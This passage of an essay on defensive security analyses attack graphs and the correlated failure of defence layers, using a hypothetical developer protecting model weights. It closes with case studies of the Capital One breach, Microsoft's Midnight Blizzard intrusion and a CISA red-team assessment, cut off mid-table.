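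The set with the fewest fixes may not take the least work. Suppose that removing S would take ten days, X twenty, E1 five and E2 two. Removing both footholds, E1 and E2, would then take seven days, less than removing either choke point. But this choice is more fragile, because if the developer has overlooked a third person who can edit build jobs, a path stays open that removing S or X would still block. Removing only X, however, fails if there is a second route out of the network.

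### Why the cheapest set is hard to find

Once a program has built a dependency graph, it can quickly check whether a proposed set of fixes works. It deletes the facts that the fixes remove, applies the rules again and checks whether the target is still reachable. It can also quickly find a set with no unnecessary fixes. It starts with every available fix, tries leaving out one at a time, and puts a fix back only if the target becomes reachable without it. The result depends on the order in which the program tries the fixes. For the invented developer, it ends with {E1, E2} if it tries leaving out S and X first, and with either {S} or {X} if it starts with the two footholds.

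Finding the cheapest set of fixes is much harder. Each path depends on a list of facts, and the defender has to choose at least one fact from every list at the lowest total cost. When every fact costs the same to fix, this is the minimum hitting set problem, and Jha and colleagues proved that finding the fewest attack steps to block is equivalent to it. The problem is NP-complete, so most computer scientists expect that no method can solve every large case quickly. Checking every combination is impractical, since even 40 possible fixes form about 1.1 trillion sets.

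The difficulty comes from fixes that affect many steps at once. In a graph of whole situations, if each fix removed exactly one edge, well-known algorithms could find in reasonable time the cheapest way to separate the start from the target. But a software update removes a flaw from every machine that runs the software, and one change to a group may close hundreds of steps. The value of a fix then depends on which others the defender has chosen. Phillips and Swiler found that deciding where to place monitors was likewise easy if each monitor watched one edge and hard if each watched several.

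Jha and colleagues described an approximate method that repeatedly blocks whichever attack step appears in the most remaining attacks, counting two paths as the same attack if they use the same steps. If the most common step appears in 1,000 attacks, this method blocks at most about 7.5 times as many steps as necessary. Guaranteeing much better is difficult, since Phillips and Swiler showed that even getting close to the best choice of defences is computationally hard in general. Sheyner and Wing similarly converted the problem into a standard form and used textbook approximations in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*.

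These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. Phillips and Swiler noted that researchers had already done extensive work on exact and nearly exact solutions to a closely related problem, assigning airline crews to flights. The bigger difficulty in practice is probably putting a cost on each fix, because a program can't tell from a list of permissions whether somebody needs one of them to do their job.

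### Graphs of identities and permissions

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes a Microsoft system of the same name that tackled this difficulty in a graph containing no software flaws. The system was designed to combat what the paper calls identity snowball attacks. When people log in to a computer at work, the computer usually stores a ticket that lets it act for them, so that they don't have to keep entering a password. An attacker who controls the computer can use the ticket. If its owner is an administrator of other machines, the attacker can take those over too, collect the tickets of everyone logged in there, and repeat the process. This doesn't exploit a weakness in the login system, which has to trust computers this way to work as intended.

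Heat-ray's graph has three kinds of node, for machines, accounts and groups. An edge means that whoever controls the first node can control the second, and there are four kinds:

- from a machine to an account that has logged in to it
- from an account to a group it belongs to
- from an account to a machine it administers
- from a group to a machine its members administer

The researchers applied the system to an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They found that an attacker who compromised almost any machine could then compromise many others. They blamed "locally reasonable decisions" to grant privileges, which large organisations had no tools to assess together.

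An organisation of that size has no single target to protect, so Heat-ray looks for a sparsest cut, a small group of edges whose removal separates large parts of the graph from each other. It then proposes the corresponding changes to an administrator, who accepts some and rejects others. A machine-learning program uses these decisions to estimate which other changes the administrator would accept, and Heat-ray adjusts the weight of each edge and searches for a new cut. The administrator therefore never has to label the permissions that people need.

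After a few hours of an administrator's time, the proposed changes would reduce by 96% the number of machines from which an attacker could reach a large part of the organisation. Many of the changes addressed mundane problems. Some people still had privileges from former jobs. Sometimes an administrator had given a very large group access to one machine for convenience and forgotten to withdraw it. Automated scripts logged in to many machines with one powerful account, which left a valuable ticket on each of them. The researchers fixed one such script with fewer than 20 lines of new code.

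The 96% was measured on the graph, not by counting failed attacks. It comes from one organisation, because few would share data that attackers could use as a map. At the time, Dunagan and colleagues knew of no identity snowball attack on a large company's internal network. Still, the result is encouraging because, although finding good cuts may be intractable in the worst case, a modest set of changes removed most of the danger in this very large network.

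BloodHound, a free tool released in 2016, brought similar graphs to a much wider audience. It collects data from Active Directory, the Microsoft service that many organisations use to manage accounts and permissions. Like Heat-ray, it maps group memberships, administrator rights and the machines where people are logged in. It also includes permissions such as the right to reset another user's password or add members to a group. A user can then search for the shortest path from an ordinary account to one that controls the whole directory. Attackers can run the same search with little access, since an ordinary account can read much of the directory. The abstract of the Black Hat talk *Breaking the Attack Graph* (2018) contrasted attackers, who had long thought in graphs, with defenders, who had long thought in lists of users and the resources they may access.

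A graph of this kind shows only the forms of control that its designers included. Heat-ray's four kinds of edge would miss the invented developer's path, because none of them connects the developer to the build service's account, S. Somebody would have to add an edge from "may edit build jobs" to S. This gap may be becoming more important. SpecterOps (2025), the company that maintains BloodHound, reports that software identities now outnumber human ones. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but service accounts like S do tend to multiply as organisations automate more.

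### How accurate the predictions are

An attack graph tool can apply its rules perfectly and still be wrong about the network. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with real attacks, and knew of no earlier test of this kind. They set up 199 machines in the networks of eight fictitious organisations, with scripts that simulated staff email and web browsing based on patterns from real offices. Two teams of Swedish defence specialists had 48 hours to break in and find hidden keys, using only public tools and known flaws.

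Given accurate information about the network's layout and the results of a commercial vulnerability scanner, MulVAL predicted which machines an outside attacker could take over completely.

| MulVAL's prediction | Machines taken over | Machines not taken over | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The teams took over machines that MulVAL had marked as safe at more than three times the rate of the others. Its predictions were correct for 46% of the machines. Predicting that no machine would be taken over would have been correct for about 80%.

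The errors on the 74 machines that survived count less against the tool than those on the 34 that fell, because the 74 may have been vulnerable and the teams might have reached them with more time. Sommestad and Sandström traced the errors on the 34 to two causes. First, the scanner had missed every flaw that the teams used on those machines, including a well-known Windows flaw that helped them take over 24 machines. Even when the researchers added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL predicted only 7 of the 34. The second cause was that MulVAL treated every remote attack as giving an ordinary user's access, when these flaws gave full control.

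With both problems corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks. But the second correction, which counted any level of access as a success, also made it predict success against the vast majority of the machines that had survived, so its predictions were little help in deciding what to fix first. MulVAL had also found 495,360 paths through the eight networks, far too many for anyone to read.

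Sommestad and Sandström acknowledged that their test was limited to one tool, one scanner and two teams. The machines were also more out of date than a typical company's, although this should have made the task easier, since old flaws are the best documented. The researchers saw little reason to doubt the tool's logic, and expected similar tools to share its weaknesses because they rely on the same data. The results apply less directly to permission graphs, which are built from the group memberships and access rights stored in the directory rather than from a scanner's estimate of which flaws a machine has.

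Permission graphs have a different problem, which is that their data goes stale. Heat-ray collected logins over about a week. An administrator who logs in to an unusual machine the following week creates an edge that the graph doesn't contain, and it may be the only edge connecting two parts of the network. Configuration data goes stale too. Phillips and Swiler thought that updating it by hand would be so tedious and error-prone that it could seriously limit their system's usefulness, and suggested that each machine report its settings automatically. They also warned that the collected data would be very valuable to an attacker.

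Human behaviour is hard to put into a rule. MulVAL lets an analyst label users "incompetent", meaning they will fall for deception. This was accurate in the Swedish test, where the scripts clicked every link and opened every attachment, but real employees do so only sometimes. Treating every employee as certain to be fooled puts footholds everywhere in the graph, while treating them all as careful leaves out some of the most common ways in. Other human steps, such as a help desk resetting a password for a convincing caller, are missing because nobody thought to write a rule for them. In the invented developer's graph, E1 is a plain fact, but it stands for an engineer who might or might not believe a particular message.

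### Flaws that nobody has reported

Scanners can't find a zero-day, a software flaw for which no fix exists when an attacker uses it. An analyst can still ask how much a network's security depends on there being none. Janse van Rensburg developed a way to build attack graphs from a network's layout alone. Because these graphs don't rely on data about known flaws, they can include attacks that use unknown ones.

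The measure called k-zero-day safety is the smallest number, k, of distinct unknown flaws that an attacker would need to reach the target. To calculate it, the analyst assumes that any service or control might contain an unknown flaw and adds the steps that such flaws would allow to the graph. A higher k is better because the attacker has to find more unreported flaws.

For the invented developer, k is 0 because both paths to the weights use only approved permissions. Installing every available software update would not change this. Removing S would raise k to 1, because the attacker would then need something like an unknown flaw in the weight store's access check. Removing X as well would raise k to 2, because the attacker would also need a way past the egress filter. Removing S is enough to block both known paths, but removing X as well helps against an attacker who has one zero-day.

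The definition counts only distinct flaws. If the weight store and the egress filter both relied on the same software, one unknown flaw in it might defeat both, and k would be 1 despite the two fixes. An analyst who doesn't know about the shared software will overestimate k.

Calculating k exactly is hard in general because a single flaw can open steps in many places, which is much the same reason that finding the cheapest set of fixes is hard. Checking whether k is above some small number is easier. With 1,000 possible flaws, a program can test each flaw alone and then every pair, and if none of these opens a path to the target, k is at least 3. However, the measure treats all unknown flaws as equally hard to find, so a network that depends on two fragile programs gets the same score as one that depends on two robust ones.

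## Whether layers of defence fail independently

The k-zero-day measure counts the unknown flaws an attacker needs, but it doesn't give the chance of getting past every layer of defence. People usually estimate that chance by multiplying the layers' failure rates. If three layers each fail to stop 10% of attacks, this gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Dark Reading's *When Layers On Layers Of Security Equals LOL Security* gives a commercial example from a brief by the testing company NSS Labs, which presented the calculation as a mistake because many of the attacks that pass one product also pass the other. In the example, multiplying implies that two products that each let through one attack in 100 would together let through only one in 10,000.

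Multiplying is correct only if the layers fail independently, which means that the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails. For three layers A, B and C, the formula that always holds is

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed)

In the formula, the term for B is the rate at which B fails against attacks that have already beaten A. The usual argument uses 10% for all three terms, but testing B alone measures how often it fails against attacks in general. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, their joint failure rate can be anywhere from 0, if every attack is stopped by at least one layer, to 10%, if all three miss exactly the same attacks.

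### When one cause defeats every layer

A common-cause failure is the failure of several layers through one shared cause. Suppose that an event with a probability of 0.02 defeats all three layers at once. It might be the takeover of a sign-in service that all three trust, as in a real case in the next section. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, so when the event doesn't happen, each must fail with a probability q for which 0.02 + 0.98q = 0.1. This makes q about 0.082. If the layers are otherwise independent,

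P(all fail) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

The joint rate is about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the layers' individual rates. The expected results for 10,000 attacks show how the difference grows with each layer.

| | Pass the first layer | Pass the first two | Pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Layers with the shared cause | 1,000 | 265 | 205 |

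With the shared cause of failure, the second layer fails against 27% of the attacks that reach it and the third against 77%. Testing the three layers separately would still show a 10% failure rate for each.

Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the joint failure rate only from 2.05% to 2.00%, whereas a fourth layer that failed independently would reduce it tenfold. Halving the probability of the shared event would reduce the joint failure rate to about 1.07%, even if each layer still failed 10% of the time overall.

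When layers fail together, the cause is often a component they all depend on. Rahul Kashyap of the security company Bromium told Dark Reading that every protection on an office computer depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who controls the kernel can therefore defeat them all.

Reliability engineers have long dealt with this problem in hardware such as backup pumps and generators. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model, which splits the failure probability p of each component into two parts. A fraction β of failures comes from causes that disable all the components together, and the remaining failures are independent. For n components,

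P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

In the example above, p is 0.1 and β is 0.2, which gives 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05% again. The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first doesn't change, so adding components can't bring the joint rate below βp.

Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures in similar equipment. Few organisations have comparable records for their security controls, so β is usually a guess. The model is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component, but a real one might disable only two out of three. Even so, a rough guess at β is probably better than multiplying the individual failure probabilities, which amounts to assuming β is zero.

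### Separately written programs that fail together

Having different people build each layer might avoid shared causes of failure. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. The engineers hoped that different teams would make different mistakes.

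In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random test cases and compared the output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

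Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was correct on more than 99% of the cases. If the versions had failed independently, their separate failure rates would imply about 126 cases on which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two cases eight versions failed at once.

Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, each program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so the mistakes didn't come from one set of lectures. When the researchers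 asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson described their subject as one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

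Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that the experiment's three-version voting systems were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single version. However, some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is not much help to someone who has to vouch for a particular system.

Cost used to limit the method, since N versions cost roughly N times as much to write as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have started experimenting with many implementations of one specification. If the same model writes all of them, they could all contain the same misconception. The 1986 result is a good reason to measure how often such versions fail together before relying on a vote.

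### Why hard cases defeat several layers

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect correlated failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on the input x, so that θ is high for difficult inputs and low for easy ones. Suppose that two teams work entirely separately. For any particular input x, their programs both fail with probability θ(x)², as independence requires. But for an input that arrives at random, the probability is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, which is

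P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

The probability that both programs fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. Because the variance is never negative, the probability is at least that product. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the programs fail independently only if every input that can arrive is equally difficult. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

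Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs. One arrives 99% of the time and never causes a failure. The other four together arrive 1% of the time, and the probability that a program fails on one of these ranges from 10% to 70%. A randomly chosen program then fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail about 0.0034% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher.

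The mathematics also applies to security layers if x is an attack and θ(x) is the probability that a layer misses it. Some attacks are harder to recognise than others, perhaps because they closely resemble ordinary work, so two products can miss the same attacks even if they share no code or staff.

Littlewood and Miller generalised this model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to cover versions that teams build by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

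P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, but unlike a variance it can also be negative. Two layers that are strong in different places can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that half of all attacks arrive in documents and half through web pages. Layer A misses 1% of the document attacks and 19% of the web attacks, so it misses 10% overall. Together, layers A and B miss 1.81% of attacks if B has the same pattern, 0.19% if B has the opposite pattern, and 1% if the layers fail independently. Each layer's overall failure rate is 10% in all three cases, so measuring those rates can't distinguish between them.

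*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) used this theory to distinguish several ways of making layers diverse. Designers can keep the layers separate, for example by using different teams and power supplies, but this achieves independence at best, because some common influence nearly always remains. They can also require the layers to work by different methods. Better still, if they know which attacks each layer tends to miss, they can choose layers whose weaknesses don't overlap. The best pair of products may therefore not be the two with the best individual scores.

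### Exploits that pass several products

In *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, Frei (2013) analysed NSS Labs' tests of 37 security products from 24 vendors against as many as 1,711 exploits, which are pieces of code or data that take advantage of a flaw. The products included intrusion prevention systems and firewalls, which inspect network traffic, and endpoint products, which run on the user's own computer. Frei compared how often two products missed the same exploit with the rate expected if they failed independently, calculated by multiplying their individual miss rates.

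| Pairs within one test | Average miss rate alone | Both miss, by multiplying | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion prevention, 2012 | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% |
| Firewalls, 2012 | 8.9% | 0.74% | 1.06% |
| Firewalls, 2013 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% |
| Endpoint products, 2012 | 45.4% | 20.51% | 26.00% |

Only 19 of the 606 pairs of network products, some of which combined different types, blocked every exploit. Multiplying the two products' individual failure rates underestimated the joint failure rate for 554 of the pairs (91%), by a factor of 6.1 on average and 87 in the worst case. Mixing types didn't remove the problem, since the measured rate was still 2.8 times the prediction when Frei paired the 2012 intrusion prevention systems with the 2013 firewalls.

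Eight exploits passed all nine firewalls in the 2013 test, although the independence model predicted that none would pass more than three. The beta-factor model comes closer, predicting about 13 with a β of about 0.2, which fits the figures for pairs of these firewalls. It overestimates because some of the shared weaknesses affected several firewalls but not all nine.

Frei attributed the correlation to vendors' reliance on the same threat intelligence and vulnerability research. That is plausible, but the tests didn't rule out the other explanation, that some exploits are harder for any product to detect. The results also count each exploit once, however often attackers use it, and the endpoint test had only 43 exploits. The exact percentages are too old to describe current products. Still, the direction of the error was the same in every group, and the tests used no zero-days, which would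 probably be harder to detect for products that recognise known attacks.

### Probabilities on an attack graph

Attack graphs contain alternative routes as well as successive barriers, so combining their probabilities takes two rules. Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (2008), give each step a score, which is the fraction of attackers who can and will take it once they have everything it requires. If a step needs two conditions, their method multiplies the probabilities of the conditions and the step's own score. If either of two steps gives the attacker the same thing, the probability of getting it is

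P(1 or 2) = P(1) + P(2) − P(1) × P(2)

The subtraction avoids double-counting attackers who could succeed both ways. In a toy network with a file server and a database server, the method combines eight scores into a figure of 0.087, meaning that about 9% of attackers would gain full control of the database server. Wang and colleagues assumed that the steps are independent and left removing that assumption to future work.

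For the invented developer, suppose that an attacker gains the engineer's account (E1) with probability 0.2 and the contractor's account (E2) with probability 0.1. Let the chance of successfully using the build service's permission (S) be 0.5, and the chance of getting data out through the storage provider (X) also be 0.5. These chances are below 1 even though both routes are open, because some attackers won't notice them. If the four events are independent, the attacker gets at least one account with probability

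0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.28

and gets the weights out with probability 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.07.

An analyst might instead calculate each path separately. The engineer's path has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the contractor's path has 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Combining the two as if they were independent gives

0.05 + 0.025 − 0.05 × 0.025 ≈ 0.074

This is slightly too high because the calculation includes a separate chance of completing the shared steps, S and X, on each path. An attacker who overlooks S from the engineer's account will also overlook it from the contractor's. The probability that both paths work is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, but the calculation subtracts only 0.00125.

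The error from assuming independence can be much larger. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes an attacker who must first succeed at one step and can then use any of five others to reach the goal. Each step works half the time. The correct probability of reaching the goal is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.48, but treating the five paths as independent gives 0.76.

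Wang and colleagues' method would give the correct result for the invented developer, because the paths merge before they reach S and X, but not for the five-path example, because the shared step comes before the paths divide. Homer and colleagues observed that paths in graphs of real networks often share steps, and they developed a method that keeps track of this overlap. Their method also avoids double-counting when an attacker loops back to a machine they already control.

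If two alternative routes tend to succeed or fail together, assuming they are independent makes the network look weaker than it is, because the second route adds less to the attacker's chances than the assumption implies. If two barriers tend to fail together, the same assumption makes the network look stronger than it is. Suppose that the weight store and the egress filter have the same administrator, and that an attacker who can get past one can always get past the other. The chance of getting past both is then 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the final probability doubles from 0.07 to 0.14. This matters far more to the developer than the difference between 0.07 and 0.074.

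All these results depend on the probabilities assigned to individual steps, and Homer and colleagues admit that accurate ones are virtually impossible to obtain. Wang and colleagues suggest deriving them from CVSS scores, but those measure severity rather than the chance that an attacker will succeed. The calculations are probably more useful for comparing two designs of the same network than for estimating how likely a theft is.

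### Attackers choose their routes

The probabilities so far are averages over many attacks. Averages suit accidents such as power cuts, which aren't aimed at the weakest defence. An attacker, however, can buy the same security products as the target, test attacks on them in private and use only one that works. The 2013 firewalls missed 4% of exploits on average, but eight exploits passed all nine, so an attacker with any one of those eight could get through any of the firewalls. According to Dark Reading, Kashyap similarly took a publicly known piece of attack software and kept adjusting it until it got past seven layers of endpoint defences.

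In the example of document and web attacks, an attacker who can choose the type of attack gains more when the layers share a weakness. If both layers are weak against web attacks, they miss 1.81% of an even mixture of the two types but 3.61% of web attacks. If the layers have opposite weaknesses, they miss 0.19% of either type, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them.

Differences in attackers' ability can also correlate the failures of layers that have nothing in common. Suppose that 90% of attackers are amateurs who beat any given layer 2% of the time, and 10% are experts who beat it 82% of the time. Each layer then fails against 10% of attacks overall. Multiplying the overall rates for three layers suggests that all three fail 0.1% of the time. Even if the layers are independent for any one attacker, the actual rate is about 5.5%, or 55 times as high, and nearly all these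 failures involve experts. A failure rate therefore means little unless it specifies the class of attacker, as RAND's security levels do.

Past frequencies can also stop being useful once the defences change. If the invented developer makes its engineers much harder to deceive, attackers may target contractors more, which would raise E2. An attacker who learns that several layers share a sign-in service has reason to concentrate on that service, so β isn't a fixed property of the equipment the way it roughly is for pumps.

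Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability in security because, even when an attack is deliberate, the defender doesn't know who will attack, when, or which flaw they will have found. They accept that once a hole is discovered, intruders may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. Their main argument is that anyone who says a system is secure enough has already made a judgement about likelihood, and writing it down as a probability lets other people check the reasoning. This seems right, as long as the calculation includes the attacker's ability to choose.

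### What layers are still good for

Correlated layers can still be well worth having. In the shared-cause example, three layers reduce the failure rate from 10% to 2.05%. That is much worse than the 0.1% expected from independent layers, but the three layers stop about four-fifths of the attacks that would pass a single one. Frei found that single network products missed 5.8% of exploits on average, while pairs missed 0.8%. Endpoint products missed far more, but pairing them reduced the miss rate from 45.4% to 26.0%.

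Even if two layers don't fail independently, the pair can't miss more attacks of any given type than the better layer would miss alone, as long as the layers don't interfere with each other. Littlewood and Strigini use this to calculate an upper limit on the miss rate of a pair of intrusion detectors. In the example of opposite weaknesses, one layer misses only 1% of document attacks and the other only 1% of web attacks, so the pair misses at most 1% whichever type the attacker chooses.

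OscarD (2025) notes in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that a layer unlikely to stop an attack can still delay it, make it more expensive and reveal that it is happening. Suppose a layer never stops an expert but always takes two days to get through. Its failure rate against experts is 100%, but it could still save the weights if the security team notices the intruder on the first day and responds on the second. Calculations that count only whether each layer eventually fails omit this benefit.

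The chance of detection can grow with each step in a chain. If each of four steps has a 30% chance of alerting the security team, an attacker has about a 24% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.7⁴). But this calculation also assumes independence. If all the alerts go to one logging system and the attacker can switch it off, later steps may add almost nothing to the chance of detection.

How much redundancy helps depends on the threat. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers look up internet names. Local accidents such as fires are close to independent, so they are very unlikely to disable all 13 servers at once. Physically attacking all 13 would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if they all had the same software defect, an attacker who found it could compromise all 13 with little extra work. And if corrupting a single server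 is enough to subvert the whole set, each extra server gives the attacker another target, as does each extra copy of a model's weights.

New layers can also cause harm. *Defining a Model for Defense-In-Depth* (Sullivan and Locasto) reports tests of two ordinary antivirus products running together on one system, using standard, harmless files. In about a quarter of the tests, the pairing caused protection to fail. OscarD adds that more layers make a system harder to understand as a whole and give attackers more interactions to exploit.

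OscarD also argues that one highly secure layer may be better than many weak ones against a sufficiently capable attacker, since a state with zero-days could get past any number of consumer-grade products. This is a fair criticism of spending a limited budget on more weak layers, but a less convincing reason to rely on one strong layer, because nobody can be sure that a strong layer has no flaw. A developer protecting model weights would probably do best with a few strong layers that fail for different reasons.

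### What would justify multiplying

Testing the layers together gives the most direct evidence. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 demands in a row without failing to give 99% confidence that it fails on no more than 0.1% of demands, the figure in the usual argument for three layers. For 0.01%, it must handle about 46,000. The test cases also have to resemble what the system will face in use, which is difficult to arrange when attackers can change their methods.

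A smaller test can at least reveal that the layers are not independent. Testers can collect 100 varied attacks that have beaten the first layer and try them on the second. If the layers are independent, about 10 should get through, compared with about 27 in the shared-cause example. The attacks have to include some on whatever the layers share, such as the sign-in service, or the test will miss the most important correlation.

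Testers should also report results by type of attack instead of as one average. Littlewood and Strigini show that an analyst can multiply the layers' miss rates within a type if the layers fail independently on each particular attack and at least one layer is equally likely to miss every attack of that type. The analyst can then average the products across types. Shared conditions count as part of the type, since heavy network traffic, for example, might make two detectors miss more attacks at the same time. If the attacker can choose the type of attack, the analyst should use the result for the worst type instead of the average.

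Test results that suggest independence are more convincing when there is also a reason to expect it. The developer could list everything that each layer depends on, including its software, credentials, administrators, suppliers and sources of threat intelligence, and look for anything that appears under more than one layer. A single shared administrator account is enough to rule out multiplying the layers' failure rates. Different brand names are weak evidence of independence, as the NSS Labs results show. Even layers with no shared dependencies may still fail together on the hard cases that Eckhardt and Lee described.

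When failure probabilities are very small, it may be impossible to get evidence that layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for extremely reliable software, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted. RAND calls for eight independent layers at SL5. If each layer failed 10% of the time and the failures were independent, all eight would fail together one time in 100 million. If just 1% of each layer's failures came from a cause common to all eight, they would fail together at least one time in 1,000.

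## Documented chains, link by link

Published records of attacks and tests show what state the controls along a path were in when somebody got through them. Four cases have enough public detail to examine link by link:

- the theft of customer data from the American bank Capital One in 2019
- a Russian intrusion at Microsoft in 2023 and 2024
- a test that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran on a critical infrastructure organisation
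- a test against OpenAI in July 2026 by the security company Hacktron

Each control on these paths was sound, weak or absent. A control was weak if it had a fault or let through more than it should have, and absent if it didn't exist or didn't cover the system the attacker used.

Overly broad permissions, like S in the invented example, could count as sound or weak. In the cases below, they are labeled weak and noted as too broad, so that they can be counted either way afterwards.

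### Capital One, 2019

On 22 and 23 March 2019, an attacker copied nearly 30 gigabytes of credit card application data from cloud storage that Capital One rented from AWS. The breach affected about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. In *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, Novaes Neto, Madnick and colleagues reconstructed the attacker's path from court records and outside analyses, and compared each step with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a widely adopted set of recommended controls.

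The attacker first sent requests that the bank's web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, should have stopped. This control was weak because the bank had misconfigured it, and the firewall relayed the requests to an internal AWS service.

The internal service gives temporary credentials to software running on a cloud machine. It responded because the requests came from an authorized machine, so this control was sound. The firewall had become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

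The credentials belonged to a role, an AWS identity similar to a service account, that the bank had apparently created for the firewall. This role could list and read the data in more than 700 of the bank's storage areas, so the storage service correctly let the attacker do both. Novaes Neto and colleagues concluded that the bank had followed the NIST framework's recommendations for managing credentials, but not its recommendation to limit each identity to the access it needs.

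Some of the stolen data was encrypted. Capital One said that the unauthorised access "also enabled the decrypting of data", but did not explain how. The encryption probably let any caller with the right permission read the data, as AWS's storage encryption does, in which case the encryption itself was sound.

Finally, the attacker copied the data to a computer outside the bank. The bank had no control that blocked a copy of this size or raised an alarm. Its logs had recorded the commands, but nobody acted on the entries. Capital One found out about the theft four months later, when an outsider emailed to say that its data was on a public website.

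### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, 2023 to 2024

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. In January 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that the group had broken into its corporate email in an attack that began in late November 2023. The company said the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products or services.

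Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes the attack's individual steps. The group first tried common passwords. Login systems usually block an account after too many failed attempts. That limit was sound, but the group stayed below it by making only a few attempts on a limited number of accounts. It sent them through home internet connections to hide where they came from.

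The attacker guessed the password to an old account in a test environment. The account didn't have multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Microsoft said that its policy would have required multifactor authentication if the same team had set up the environment in 2024.

Using this account, the group took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. This control was weak because the access was too broad for a test application, and Microsoft gave no reason for it.

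The group then created more applications and a new user account to approve them, and used the old application's authority to give the new applications access to mailboxes. One control checked who could grant that access, and another checked who could open a mailbox. Both appear to have been sound, since each request came from an identity with the necessary rights. The group read email belonging to senior leaders and to cybersecurity and legal staff, initially looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself.

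Some of the emails contained secrets, including some that customers had shared with Microsoft. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using what it had found to gain, or try to gain, further access, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Any rules Microsoft had about secrets in email had failed to keep them out, so this control was weak. The company did not say which secrets opened which systems, so the controls on the repositories can't be classified.

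The chain also grew after the first announcement. In January, Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had reached source code. An account written in the first weeks of an investigation may leave out the last several links.

Microsoft's security team detected the intrusion on 12 January, about seven weeks after it began. The old application's access connected a test environment with little worth stealing to an email system where applications had valid permission to read mailboxes, so each would have looked sound to someone inspecting it alone.

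### Two CISA red team assessments

A red team is a group of authorised testers who pursue an attacker's goal by any route their rules allow. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team test that a critical infrastructure organisation requested and that lasted about three months. The team started with no inside knowledge.

The team's first attempt failed. The team sent phishing emails to 13 employees, one of whom ran two malicious files, but a security product the team hadn't known about stopped both. The product also raised an alert, which nobody read. The team then looked for a way in from the internet and found the following path.

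| What the team gained | What the step relied on | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a public web server | A known flaw in outdated software, and a remote-control script that an earlier outside tester had probably left there | Software updates: absent. Web application firewall: weak, because staff had set it only to monitor |
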